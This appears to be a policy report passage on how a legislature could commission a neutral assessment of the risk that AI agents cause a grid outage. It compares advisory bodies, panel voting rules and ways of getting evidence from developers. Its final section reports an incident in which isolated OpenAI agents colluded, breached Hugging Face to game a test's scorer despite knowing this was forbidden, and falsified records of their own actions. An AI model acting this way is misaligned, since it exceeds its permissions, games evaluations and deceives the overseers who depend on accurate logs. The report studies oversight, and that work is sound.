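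R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* lists the members' interests in AI. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which earned nearly 90 per cent of its $216 billion revenue last year from data centres and AI. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are from Oracle, which has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. Marc Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin are from Meta and Google, which build frontier models. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard know a great deal about generating electricity, which would help with the outage question, but their companies' prospects depend on demand from data centres. The headline slightly overstates the case, because the interests listed for Martinis (a quantum computing start-up) and David Friedberg (an agricultural and biotech investor) have little to do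 with frontier AI. Most of the others have an obvious conflict of interest, because if PCAST found that agents were likely to break into grid networks, Congress might pass rules that cost them a lot of money.

The members' interests could bias the report in different directions. Nobody on the March list is from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Zuckerberg and Brin would be judging their rivals, and they might gain if the report made those rivals look careless. Critics will probably concentrate on the risk that PCAST plays down the danger, but Anthropic could also object to being judged by its rivals.

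PCAST's members also depend on the president. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board directly. Scientists who advise the government have little security either. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of its volunteer expert advisers since Trump took office. Deborah Stine, who staffed PCAST under President Obama, says these councils typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them (cited in R&D World's *A science council without scientists*). Trump's council is therefore unusual mainly in how directly its members' businesses are involved.

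The PCAST report still has some value. If a council of technology executives appointed by Trump put the risk of an outage at 10 per cent, Republicans and developers would find that very hard to dismiss, because the members would be speaking against their own interests. Few Democrats would believe the same council if it put the risk at 0.1 per cent, even though it might be right. The legislature in the example doesn't know which answer it will get, so it needs a sponsor that both sides would believe either way.

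### An office that belongs to the legislature

Congress once had such a sponsor in the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, when it was arguing with presidents about supersonic airliners and missile defence and had few technical advisers of its own. A board of six senators and six representatives oversaw the office. Each party held three seats from each chamber, so even a party that controlled both chambers had only half the votes. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate.

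A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, acting on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member. The board then decided which requests to approve. For each study, the office's staff put together an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, who criticised the plan and the drafts. The staff remained responsible for the text, and the board authorised its release.

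The office generally offered options instead of recommendations. In the outage example, it might have described licensing frontier models, hardening power networks and making developers pay for damage. It would have estimated each option's cost and how much it would reduce the risk, then left the choice to Congress. It did this partly on principle, because voters had not elected the staff to decide how much risk to accept. Offering options also gave legislators less reason to attack the staff.

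In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes the neutrality of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) more to the number of people it had to please than to the character of its experts. A White House office serves only the president and is rewarded for taking his side. The OTA answered to dozens of committees led by both parties, and any of them could become an enemy. Some Republicans in the 1970s suspected it of working for Senator Edward Kennedy, who was on its board, and its later leaders took great care to avoid looking partisan. If Bimber is right, a legislature that wants neutral assessors should make them answer to several rivals at once, because neutral people who answer to one politician are unlikely to stay neutral for long.

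The office could still reach unwelcome conclusions. In 1984, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. President Reagan had already announced a programme to develop such a defence. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Republicans had just won both chambers after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. The office cost only about $22 million a year, but closing an agency was a visible cut. Critics also said that it duplicated the work of other bodies and was too slow. Its studies often took more than a year and could arrive after the vote they were meant to inform. Some conservatives still resented its work on missile defence. A few Republicans,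 notably Amo Houghton of New York, tried to save it. But the office served committees, so many ordinary members had never used it and had little reason to defend it.

The closure is a problem for Bimber's account if neutrality was supposed to keep the office open. The evidence better fits a more modest version, in which the even split protected the studies from one party's control but not the budget, which the majority sets every year. An office that avoids offending anyone may also have few strong supporters.

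Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, the Speaker in 1995, for the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment and wants Congress to rebuild its technical staff. Reopening the office would be legally simple, because Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it and would only need to fund it. For frontier AI, Congress ought to change the act as well, because it barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities. Its staff could not have tested an AI agent on a replica power grid, for example. The act did let the office's board subpoena witnesses and documents by a majority vote, which required support from at least one member of each party, so a reopened office could use that power to demand a company's incident logs.

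The German parliament has kept a similar office since 1990. The Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe for several years at a time, so the researchers have an employer outside politics and more security than an annual budget would give them. Members from each parliamentary group agree on the topics, and a committee formally accepts the finished reports. Such cooperation may be easier in Germany, where rival parties often have to govern together after an election. But Congress could adopt the long contract under its own party system.

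### A temporary commission or a select committee

A legislature that doesn't want a permanent office can appoint a commission that reports and then closes. Congress did this in 2018 with the National Security Commission on AI. Republican and Democratic leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Congress adopted many of its recommendations, often through the annual defence bill.

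The commission had an easier job than an outage panel would. Congress had asked it how to advance AI for national security, a goal both parties already shared, and many of its proposals involved spending more on research and people. Its members also included company executives such as Catz, who now sits on PCAST. They had less of a conflict of interest in recommending more investment in AI than they would have had in estimating the danger of their own products.

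The commission's timetable shows how slow this approach can be. Congress passed the law in August 2018, the commissioners didn't hold their first full meeting until March 2019, and the final report came out in March 2021. The commission also wasn't very open at first. A privacy group sued, and a federal court ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and records to the public.

Baird wants her six-month commission to report in time for a new Congress to act by the spring. She would include the leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, public interest groups, developers and independent experts. Her main precedent is a task force that the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, convened in April 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Within six months it produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to adopt the plan before the official 9/11 Commission had reported.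 But Markle, as a private foundation, could choose the members itself and start work, while Congress would first have to negotiate a law and then the appointments. Her precedent shows that experts can write a useful report within six months once they have been assembled.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a temporary committee of senators and representatives to examine the danger of AI systems building their own successors. The center leans left and already calls the threat significant and urgent, so Republicans might fairly ask whether the committee would be open to finding that the danger is small. Baird is a senior fellow at the center and advised President Biden's commerce secretary, so her commission also needs Republican sponsors to look bipartisan.

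Congress can give a select committee the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, which is a big advantage. An outage panel could use it to obtain a developer's records of every time an agent exceeded its permissions. But politicians run the committee, and the majority party can usually outvote the other members. In 2021, for example, Speaker Nancy Pelosi rejected two of the five Republicans whom their party's leader had named to the committee on the 6 January attack. The Republican leader withdrew the other three, and many Republicans dismissed the committee from then on. A joint committee with equal numbers from each party would be fairer, but it could deadlock.

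Some of the resistance comes from Democrats themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands.

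The chairs are resisting partly to keep power, since a chair who loses jurisdiction over AI loses the hearings and the chance to rewrite the bills. But they also have a reasonable case, because standing committees have specialist staff, and the staff who oversee energy know more about blackouts than a new AI committee would. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also reports that earlier working groups and new committees on AI got no further than basic proposals and road maps. Congress could meet the objection about jurisdiction by letting the select committee gather facts but not write bills.

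Members can also organise informally. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help Congress respond. It has more than two dozen members and could act quickly. But a caucus has no subpoena power and no budget of its own, so it would depend on what companies and officials chose to tell it.

### A standing government institute

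All these sponsors need somebody to test the models, and the United States already has a government body for that, CAISI in the Commerce Department. CAISI could test AI agents in a replica of a grid operator's network more easily than a new commission could, and its staff don't have to start over each time a new model comes out.

But CAISSI is poorly placed to run a politically sensitive assessment. It has a small budget and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its test reports. It has had three names under two presidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised CAISSI. A future administration could therefore reorganise or close it without repealing any law.

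The reported instruction to answer informally to a White House office makes this worse. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Neither they nor the former officials who described the arrangement gave an example of a changed finding. Still, because the centre no longer publishes, it can't easily show that its findings haven't been altered. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer sees some use in government testing.

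Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told Associated Press that CAISSI's mission is unclear if companies are also hiring their own evaluators. One sensible role would be to check those evaluators' work by repeating a sample of their tests, much as tax authorities audit a sample of company accounts. This would cost much less than testing everything, but CAISSI would need the right to publish disagreements.

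The UK AI Security Institute is the usual model for a stronger centre. Its budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, lets it run several teams at once, studying cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It publishes much of its research.

The British institute, however, is not legally independent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Developers give it access by agreement and could legally refuse. Ministers can also change its priorities. In 2025, they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Ministers have mostly supported the institute, so there has been no real test of what would happen if it published something that badly embarrassed them.

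### The sponsors compared

| Sponsor | Who appoints | Who pays | Can it compel evidence? | Who can stop publication | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force and PCAST | The president | The executive branch | Not by itself, though member agencies have powers of their own | The president, within limits that open-records law sets | 120 days for the task force |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995 | A board split evenly by party chose the director | Congress, year by year | Yes, by subpoena, if a majority of the board agreed | The board | Often more than a year |
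| Bundestag office | A research institute under contract | The Bundestag, for several years at a time | No | A parliamentary committee | Often more than a year |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021 | Committee leaders of both parties, and two cabinet secretaries | Congress | From federal agencies, but not from companies | The commissioners | About two and a half years from law to final report |
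| Baird's proposed commission | Congress would have to decide | Congress | Only if Congress gives it subpoena power | Congress would have to decide | Six months to an initial report |
| Joint select committee | Party leaders in both chambers | Congress | Yes, if Congress gives it subpoena power | Usually a majority of its members | Congress would set the deadline |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, $10 million a year | No | The Commerce Department | Fairly quick for one model, with no set time for a wider assessment |
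| UK AI Security Institute | A government department | The same department, roughly $80 million a year | No | The same department | Fairly quick for one model, with no set time for a wider assessment |

### Who should commission the outage assessment

The invented legislature has six months, or about 26 weeks. Suppose it creates a commission and takes eight weeks to agree on the members. Hiring staff and getting them security clearances takes four more weeks, and reviewing and printing the report takes another four. That leaves the commission ten weeks to gather evidence and reach a judgement. Ten weeks is enough to estimate the risk using existing tests and incident records, but probably not to build a replica grid and run agents against it.

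If the legislature relied on a task force like Trump's, it would save most of the eight weeks and might get better intelligence. But it would give up control of the question, and the head of government could withhold the answer. The opposition would also have little reason to trust a low estimate of the risk.

A rebuilt technology assessment office would offer the fairest procedure but would almost certainly miss the deadline. It would be more useful for the second and third assessments. The risk of an outage will change as new models come out and operators harden their networks, and a commission that closes after six months can't update its estimate. A legislature that expects to need an assessment every year should start building the office now, even though it needs another sponsor for the first one.

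A select committee would get the companies' records, but politicians would be in charge. A testing institute would produce good technical evidence about particular models but little about how engineers restore power. A minister could also replace the institute's director or stop the report.

A commission answerable to both parties looks like the best choice for the first assessment, if the legislature supplies what it lacks. A board of six members from each party could settle the question the assessment would answer and approve the full six-month budget at the start, so that nobody could cut funding in response to unwelcome drafts. The energy committee could promise to issue subpoenas when the board's two party leaders jointly requested them. The testing institute could supply results, which the commission would publish with its own.

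The board's rules should also require the report to be published on the agreed date unless seven of its 12 members vote to stop it, so that neither party could suppress it alone. If publication instead needed seven votes in favor, either party could block it by voting together. The legislature would still give up some speed, and companies could withhold their records if the two leaders couldn't agree on a subpoena.

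In the real Congress, a lot depends on whose consent each sponsor requires. From January, Democrats can create a House select committee by a simple majority, without Republican votes. This would be the easiest sponsor to create but probably the hardest for Republicans to accept. A joint committee would need approval from both chambers, and Republicans could hold it up in the Senate. A commission created by law would normally need Trump's signature as well. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI through the annual defence bill, and a commission on outages would also have its best chance there, since a threat to the power grid is a matter of national security.

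Congress could also commission an assessment without passing a new law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has carried out some technology assessments since the early 2000s. A committee's chair and its most senior member from the other party could sign a joint letter asking the office to examine the outage question. The office couldn't force a developer to hand over incident logs, but it has permanent staff and has worked for both parties for decades. Because both had signed the letter, members of each party would also see that their own side had asked for the answer.

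## Choosing the members and the voting rule

The board of 12 politicians can protect the outage assessment from interference, but it needs a panel of people who understand AI agents and power networks to carry it out. The board has about eight weeks to agree on the panel's members. It also has to decide how many of them must support a statement before it counts as the panel's finding. If the number is too low, members chosen by one party can outvote those chosen by the other, and if it is too high, a few members can block every finding.

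Americans usually take the 9/11 Commission as their model, because its five Republicans and five Democrats produced a unanimous report during a presidential campaign.

### How the 9/11 Commission worked

The U.S. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in 2002 through *Public Law 107-306*. President Bush appointed the chair, and the Democratic leader in the Senate appointed the vice chair. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate each chose two more members. No more than five members could belong to one party, and none could hold a government job.

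The law set no limits on members' business interests, and the first chair and vice chair both left after disputes about conflicts of interest. Henry Kissinger, Bush's first choice as chair, stepped down after 16 days because the victims' families wanted him to name his consulting firm's clients. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, became chair, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, became vice chair.

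Kean and Hamilton describe their methods in The Christian Science Monitor's *How the D's and R's faded in 9/11 commissioners' task*. They appeared on television only together and encouraged the other commissioners to appear with someone from the opposite party. Members met as one group and had dinner at each other's homes. Kean and Hamilton say no vote split along party lines.

Congressional committees usually have separate Republican and Democratic staffs. The commission had a single staff organised by subject, so a Democrat with a question about aviation security asked the same people as a Republican. The law did not require this, and the chair could hire the staff after only consulting the vice chair. In practice, Hamilton, the vice chair, approached Philip Zelikow about becoming executive director, even though Zelikow had co-written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security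 adviser. Some of the victims' relatives thought he was too close to people whose decisions the commission had to examine.

A subpoena needed either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or the votes of six of the ten members, so neither party could issue one alone. The commission issued only three, according to ABC 17 News' *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*, and none ended in court. Kean and Hamilton preferred to negotiate with the White House because they feared that a series of subpoenas would split the members and tie up the inquiry in litigation until its deadline.

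### How the text became unanimous

The law required only a majority, but Kean and Hamilton wanted all ten votes because they expected the public to ignore a report that only one party endorsed.

History News Network's *When Government Writes History*, a memoir by the historian Ernest May, the commission's senior adviser, explains how they got them. Zelikow and May planned the report as a narrative instead of a list of findings, and Hamilton saw that this would let members argue about the facts before the conclusions. The leaders kept the outline from most of the commissioners for weeks to avoid a partisan quarrel. Drafters then cut language that implied a judgement, including adjectives and adverbs. Because the plot had developed under both Bill Clinton and Bush, they could also balance a point that embarrassed one president with one that embarrassed the other.

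In July 2004, all ten members of the 9/11 Commission signed its report without a dissent, and many of its recommendations became law that December. May also gives a lot of credit to lobbying by the victims' families, so unanimity probably wasn't enough by itself.

Richard Clarke, who had advised both presidents on counterterrorism, thought the members had given up too much to reach consensus. In PBS NewsHour's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief* (2004), he complains that the controversial criticisms of both administrations "just aren't there". May partly agreed, although he had helped write the text. In an extract from his memoir (May, 2005), included in *Why the 9-11 Commission Succeeded*, he calls the report "probably too balanced" and says it was indulgent towards both presidents. The report also avoided the question of whether American foreign policy had contributed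 to the anger behind the attacks. Many of the staff had worked for the security agencies, and some expected to go back. They softened criticism of those agencies with praise that was not always deserved.

Kean and Hamilton (2004), in *Release of 9/11 Commission Report*, had already said that their purpose was not to assign blame, but that they were absolving nobody and every senior official of the period bore some responsibility. They later said that the report names the top officials and describes what they did, so readers can judge for themselves. This is a fair answer to Clarke but a weaker one to May, who complained that the report sometimes printed two contradictory claims and left readers to guess which was true.

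An outage panel would be tempted in the same way. A member who puts the risk at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent could both sign the sentence "A serious outage cannot be ruled out", which would be useless to the legislature. The panel would also have only ten weeks. The 9/11 Commission had 18 months plus a two-month extension, and its leaders say that consensus took months of repeated meetings. The outage panel's rules therefore have to work even if the members never agree.

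### An equal commission that the Senate rejected

In 2021, House Democrats proposed a similar commission on the 6 January attack on the Capitol. The bill, printed in Congressional Record's *National Commission to Investigate the January 6 Attack on the United States* (2021), again gave each party's leaders five of the ten appointments. Subpoenas again required either agreement between the chair and vice chair or a majority vote of the members. The House passed the bill 252 to 175, with 35 Republicans in favour, according to WHYY's *Senate Republicans block plan for independent commission on Jan. 6 Capitol Riot*.

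The Senate then voted 54 to 35 to take up the bill, six votes short of the 60 it needed. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 218* records six Republicans in favour and two Democrats not voting. Even if both of those Democrats had voted for it, the bill would have needed four more Republicans.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the proposal "slanted and unbalanced", as Good Morning America reported, and said that it gave Democrats control over the process and the conclusions. The bill let the chair hire the staff after consulting the vice chair, in almost the same words as the 2002 law. But Democratic leaders would have appointed the chair in 2021, whereas the 2002 chair was a Republican. Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, proposed that the two sides appoint the staff jointly, with equal budgets. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, replied that this could produce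 a "warring staff".

The main obstacle was probably the subject of the investigation rather than the dispute about staff. The commission would have investigated the conduct of Donald Trump, whom most Republican voters still supported, and many Republican senators had little to gain from that however fair the rules were. But Democrats would have given up little by accepting some form of joint hiring, and doing so would have shown how many of the objections were sincere. Instead, the House set up a select committee, which most Republicans later dismissed.

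### What each threshold demands

On a panel of ten with five members from each party, a united party starts with five votes. It has to win over one member of the other party if a finding needs six votes, and three members if a finding needs eight. Raising the threshold also makes blocking easier, since any three members can stop a finding that needs eight votes.

The 2010 fiscal commission had nine Democrats, eight Republicans and one independent, so its two parties needed slightly different numbers of outside votes.

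| Panel | Votes needed | Outside votes a united party needs | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members, five from each party | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Fiscal commission, 18 members | 10 | 1 for Democrats, 2 for Republicans | 9 |
| | 14 | 5 for Democrats, 6 for Republicans | 5 |
| | 18 | 9 for Democrats, 10 for Republicans | 1 |

At every threshold shown for the ten-member panel, either party can veto a finding if its members vote together. This protects both sides only if the panel is evenly split. Just Security notes that some congressional commissions had six members from one party and four from the other. On one of these, the commission on the 2008 financial crisis, the six Democratic appointees endorsed the main report and all four Republican appointees dissented, so the public got rival accounts of the crisis.

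President Obama set up the fiscal commission to find a plan to reduce the federal deficit. The White House's *National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform* (2010) required 14 of the 18 members to approve a final report. Only 11 supported the plan, so it never went to Congress as the commission's recommendation. Most accounts describe a vote of 11 to 7, though Harsch, who covered the commission for the farming news service Agri-Pulse, says the members never held a formal vote because they already knew the outcome.

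The 11 supporters were five of the nine Democrats, five of the eight Republicans and the independent. The plan had a majority within each party and still failed. *Ryan and the Simpson-Bowles Commission* (Wogan and Jacobson, 2012) quotes a budget campaigner who blames the three House Republicans for voting as a bloc. Their votes would have brought the total to the required 14, but so would the votes of any three of the four Democrats who opposed the plan.

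The commission's membership may have mattered as much as the threshold. The twelve members serving in Congress split six to six on the plan, while five of the six people Obama had chosen supported it. This suggests that serving politicians find it harder to compromise on a subject their voters care about, although the sample is small and presidents tend to pick people who want a deal.

A lower threshold might not have saved the plan. Members who expected it to fail could take a position without worrying about the consequences, and in 2012 the House rejected a budget modelled on the plan by 382 votes to 38. The commission was also recommending taxes and spending cuts, which are matters of value. Paul Ryan, one of the three House Republicans on the commission, called the plan "serious and credible" but voted against it. An outage panel that kept to the facts would have a better chance of winning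 over members like him.

### The House task force of 2024

The House has already tried an evenly split group on AI. In February 2024, Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries appointed a task force of 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chairs. The task force published 89 recommendations that December. Members of both parties agreed that existing agencies should regulate AI in the sectors they already oversaw, that Congress should proceed in small steps, and that the government should support research, technical standards and training.

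The report's chapters ranged from farming to finance, but none was about AI systems escaping human control or causing a catastrophe, and the task force did not estimate how likely either was. The energy chapter was mostly about data centres' electricity use rather than the possibility of an AI agent cutting off the power supply.

Congress did not have to vote on the task force's recommendations, and most of them never became law. The task force wanted a study of how federal and state AI rules overlap, but by the following summer senators were voting on whether to freeze the state rules. The task force may have had more effect through its members, since Obernolte later wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat.

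An evenly split panel can reach agreement by avoiding the subjects that divide its members. The outage panel would find this harder if its mandate specified the event, the period and the form its answer must take.

### How the National Academies form a committee

The US National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science, choose committee members mainly for their expertise. Their staff agree on the question with the sponsor, then collect nominations. The sponsor can suggest names but doesn't pick the committee. The Academies announce a provisional list, and a federal law requires them to publish members' names and short biographies and to let the public comment (ORI, the government's research integrity office, reproduces the text). According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the comment period lasts 20 days and reopens if a new member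 joins.

Each provisional member also confidentially discloses possible conflicts of interest and sources of bias. The committee discusses its balance in a closed session at its first event, and the Academies can change the membership afterwards.

The National Academies treat a strong opinion differently from a financial interest. If an engineer has written that fears about AI are exaggerated, the Academies can add somebody who disagrees. But if an engineer owns shares in OpenAI, adding someone with shares in Anthropic just gives the committee two conflicts of interest. Their policy is to exclude people with a conflict unless they can't find anyone available who has the expertise and no conflict. They must then disclose the exception on their website.

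The committee hears much of its evidence in public but deliberates in private, so members can change their minds without having to explain themselves to reporters. The sponsor doesn't approve the text. Outside experts review the draft anonymously, and the committee has to answer their comments before the Academies release the report.

These rules have failed at times. Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies tightened them after it emerged that some committee members had not disclosed ties to industry. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the government, objected that the policy ignored any asset worth less than $15,000. That exemption would be a particular problem for AI, because shares in a private company are hard to value and can be worth ten times as much after the next funding round.

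Publishing the list also gives interested parties a chance to attack it. In its *NASEM Committee Procedural Comment*, for example, the American Chemistry Council called for a new study director on a review of the dangers of formaldehyde. Still, a legislature should want to hear these objections before the panel starts work, because a company that stays silent during the comment period will find it harder to claim later that the panel was stacked.

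### Member, witness or reviewer

Baird would make AI developers members of her commission. Their scientists would know which records to ask for and would notice when a company's answer was evasive. But these scientists would have the same conflict of interest as most of PCAST's members, and other companies would have good reason not to show their incident logs to a panel that included a competitor's employee. May's account of the 9/11 staff also suggests that people who expect to return to an organisation tend to go easy on it, even if they are honest and nobody pressures them.

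Company scientists could contribute most of the same knowledge as witnesses, without a vote. The 9/11 Commission interviewed more than 1,200 people, mostly in private, and spent three days with Clarke. It needed the interviews because its documents alone were misleading. They dealt almost entirely with terrorism, so they didn't show how much attention officials were giving to everything else. A developer's incident logs could similarly mislead an outage panel if they recorded every time an agent exceeded its permissions but not the millions of times it stayed within them. An engineer could supply the missing context, but only if the panel knew to ask for it.

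Company reviewers, like those who commented on the *International AI Safety Report*, can correct a draft, but they see it too late for the panel to collect much new evidence. A company could also use the draft to prepare a campaign against the report.

The outage panel should use company scientists as witnesses early on and as reviewers of the technical passages at the end, but not as members. If the panel can get a scientist's knowledge through testimony, it doesn't need to give that scientist a vote, which also answers the argument that their conflicts of interest are unavoidable.

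### A panel for the outage question

The legislature needs people who are neither politicians nor employees of the companies. Ten would be enough. They could be four specialists in AI agents and computer security, three people who have run power networks or other essential services, two experts in estimating rare events, and one person who has investigated major accidents.

A national academy could collect nominations and screen them for conflicts. It should rule out anyone who works for a frontier developer or holds any shares or options in one, but allow ordinary index funds. Nominees from power companies need screening too, since a company might play down weaknesses in its own network or exaggerate them to win a subsidy. Retired operators may be the best choice. The two parties on the board would then take turns choosing from the list until each had named five members, and each could reject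 two of the other's choices.

All this could fit into eight weeks, with four for nominations and screening, three for public comment on the provisional list, and one for final changes. Security clearances might take longer. Kean, who had never worked in Washington, didn't have his until mid-March 2003, about three months after his appointment. The board should give some preference to people who already have clearances and start the paperwork for the others as soon as it publishes the list.

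Each party would name one of its five as co-chair. The co-chairs would jointly appoint a single staff director, who would organise the staff by subject, so neither party would have to trust the other's choice or pay for a separate team. If the co-chairs couldn't agree within a week, seven of the board's 12 members could choose the director. Seven votes could also break a deadlock over subpoenas.

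A statement should count as a finding if seven of the panel's ten members support it. Five members named by the same party would then need support from two members named by the other party. With a threshold of six, they would need only one, whom critics could dismiss as a defector. With eight, any three members could block a finding, and three of ten AI and power experts might well share an unusual view. If a statement got fewer than seven votes, the report would still come out on time and would show how the members had divided. The panel should not vote on the probability itself, because majority support for 4 per cent over 10 per cent would not make it the more accurate estimate.

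A party that wants the panel to support its view would do better to choose experts whom the other side's experts are likely to listen to. Each party will look up what the candidates have said about AI and may be tempted to choose the five it agrees with most, but five loyal members could not pass a finding by themselves, and if they blocked one, the public would see it.

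## Getting evidence from the companies

The ten members of the outage panel begin with little evidence of their own. They can buy access to a released AI agent and test it, and a retired engineer can explain how a control room restores power. But the developers hold every unreleased model, the results of most safety tests and the records of what their agents do in daily use. Unlike an air accident, an AI incident often leaves no wreckage to inspect, only files on the developer's servers, and the developer may lose a lot of money if the panel's estimate is high.

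Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in wider access because its business is testing models, but its argument seems right, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

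### What the panel needs and why companies withhold it

| Evidence | What it would tell the outage panel | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models, including unreleased ones | How often an agent exceeds its permissions in a copy of a grid operator's network | Outsiders might leak what the model can do, and testing ties up expensive chips |
| The company's own test results | Which failures the company already knows about | Results reveal its research methods, and bad ones could turn up in a lawsuit |
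| Incident records | How often agents misbehave in ordinary use, and how soon anyone notices | The records contain customers' data and describe security holes |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written procedures, and what the documents leave out | Staff might give away secrets or criticise the management |
| Development plans | How capable and how numerous agents may be within five years | Rivals would love to see them |

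Most of these reasons are reasonable. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions the companies' worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. That could easily happen in a small field where people change jobs often. But a company with a bad safety record would give the same reasons, so the panel can't tell from a refusal whether the company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

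### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from a developer's records in a short time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The investigation depended on a private agreement that METR and Redwood reached with OpenAI on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack. METR has publicly called for outside investigations of such incidents. OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.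 That question was sensible, but the answer might make the company look better.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. At first, they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, they received another, overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main channel of communication. They substantially revised and expanded the report after each return visit.

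They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible, and they apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark them. They recognised that the attack was not allowed. Some also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which is alarming for anyone who plans to use such records as evidence.

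Wijk and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had given them everything by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript they had. From this they concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An outage panel could check a company's incident logs in the same way, by picking known incidents from other sources, such as complaints from affected organisations, and seeing whether the logs include them.

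The investigators could not run the research model that about 95 per cent of the agents were using, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The investigation's date range excluded earlier use of unauthorised channels during training, which went back to May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A legislature would most want to know about the pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and the six-day investigation can't confirm or refute it.

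The three investigators also had more data than they could read. Transcripts often ran to millions of words each, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These AI readers made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The readers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from the readers but say that they themselves might have missed some. An outage panel that has to read logs quickly should use models from at least two developers and have people check a random sample of the models' conclusions.

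The investigation still established the basic facts of the attack in about four weeks from agreement to publication. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, covering the causes in training as well, could take weeks or months. The panel has ten weeks for all its work, so it could probably manage one or two investigations like the four-week one, but not a full inquiry at each company.

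### Voluntary access

OpenAI cooperated voluntarily in July, and most access still depends on a company's goodwill. OpenAI says that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House accord of September, and it presents its latest work with outside evaluators as part of keeping that promise. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for choosing a lenient auditor. It also gives legislatures no right to see what the auditors find.

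Anthropic went further that month, pledging to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same.

METR has since assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a good reason for secrecy, especially if the research really is dangerous, but the redactions mean that a sceptical senator must mostly take METR's word for its conclusions.

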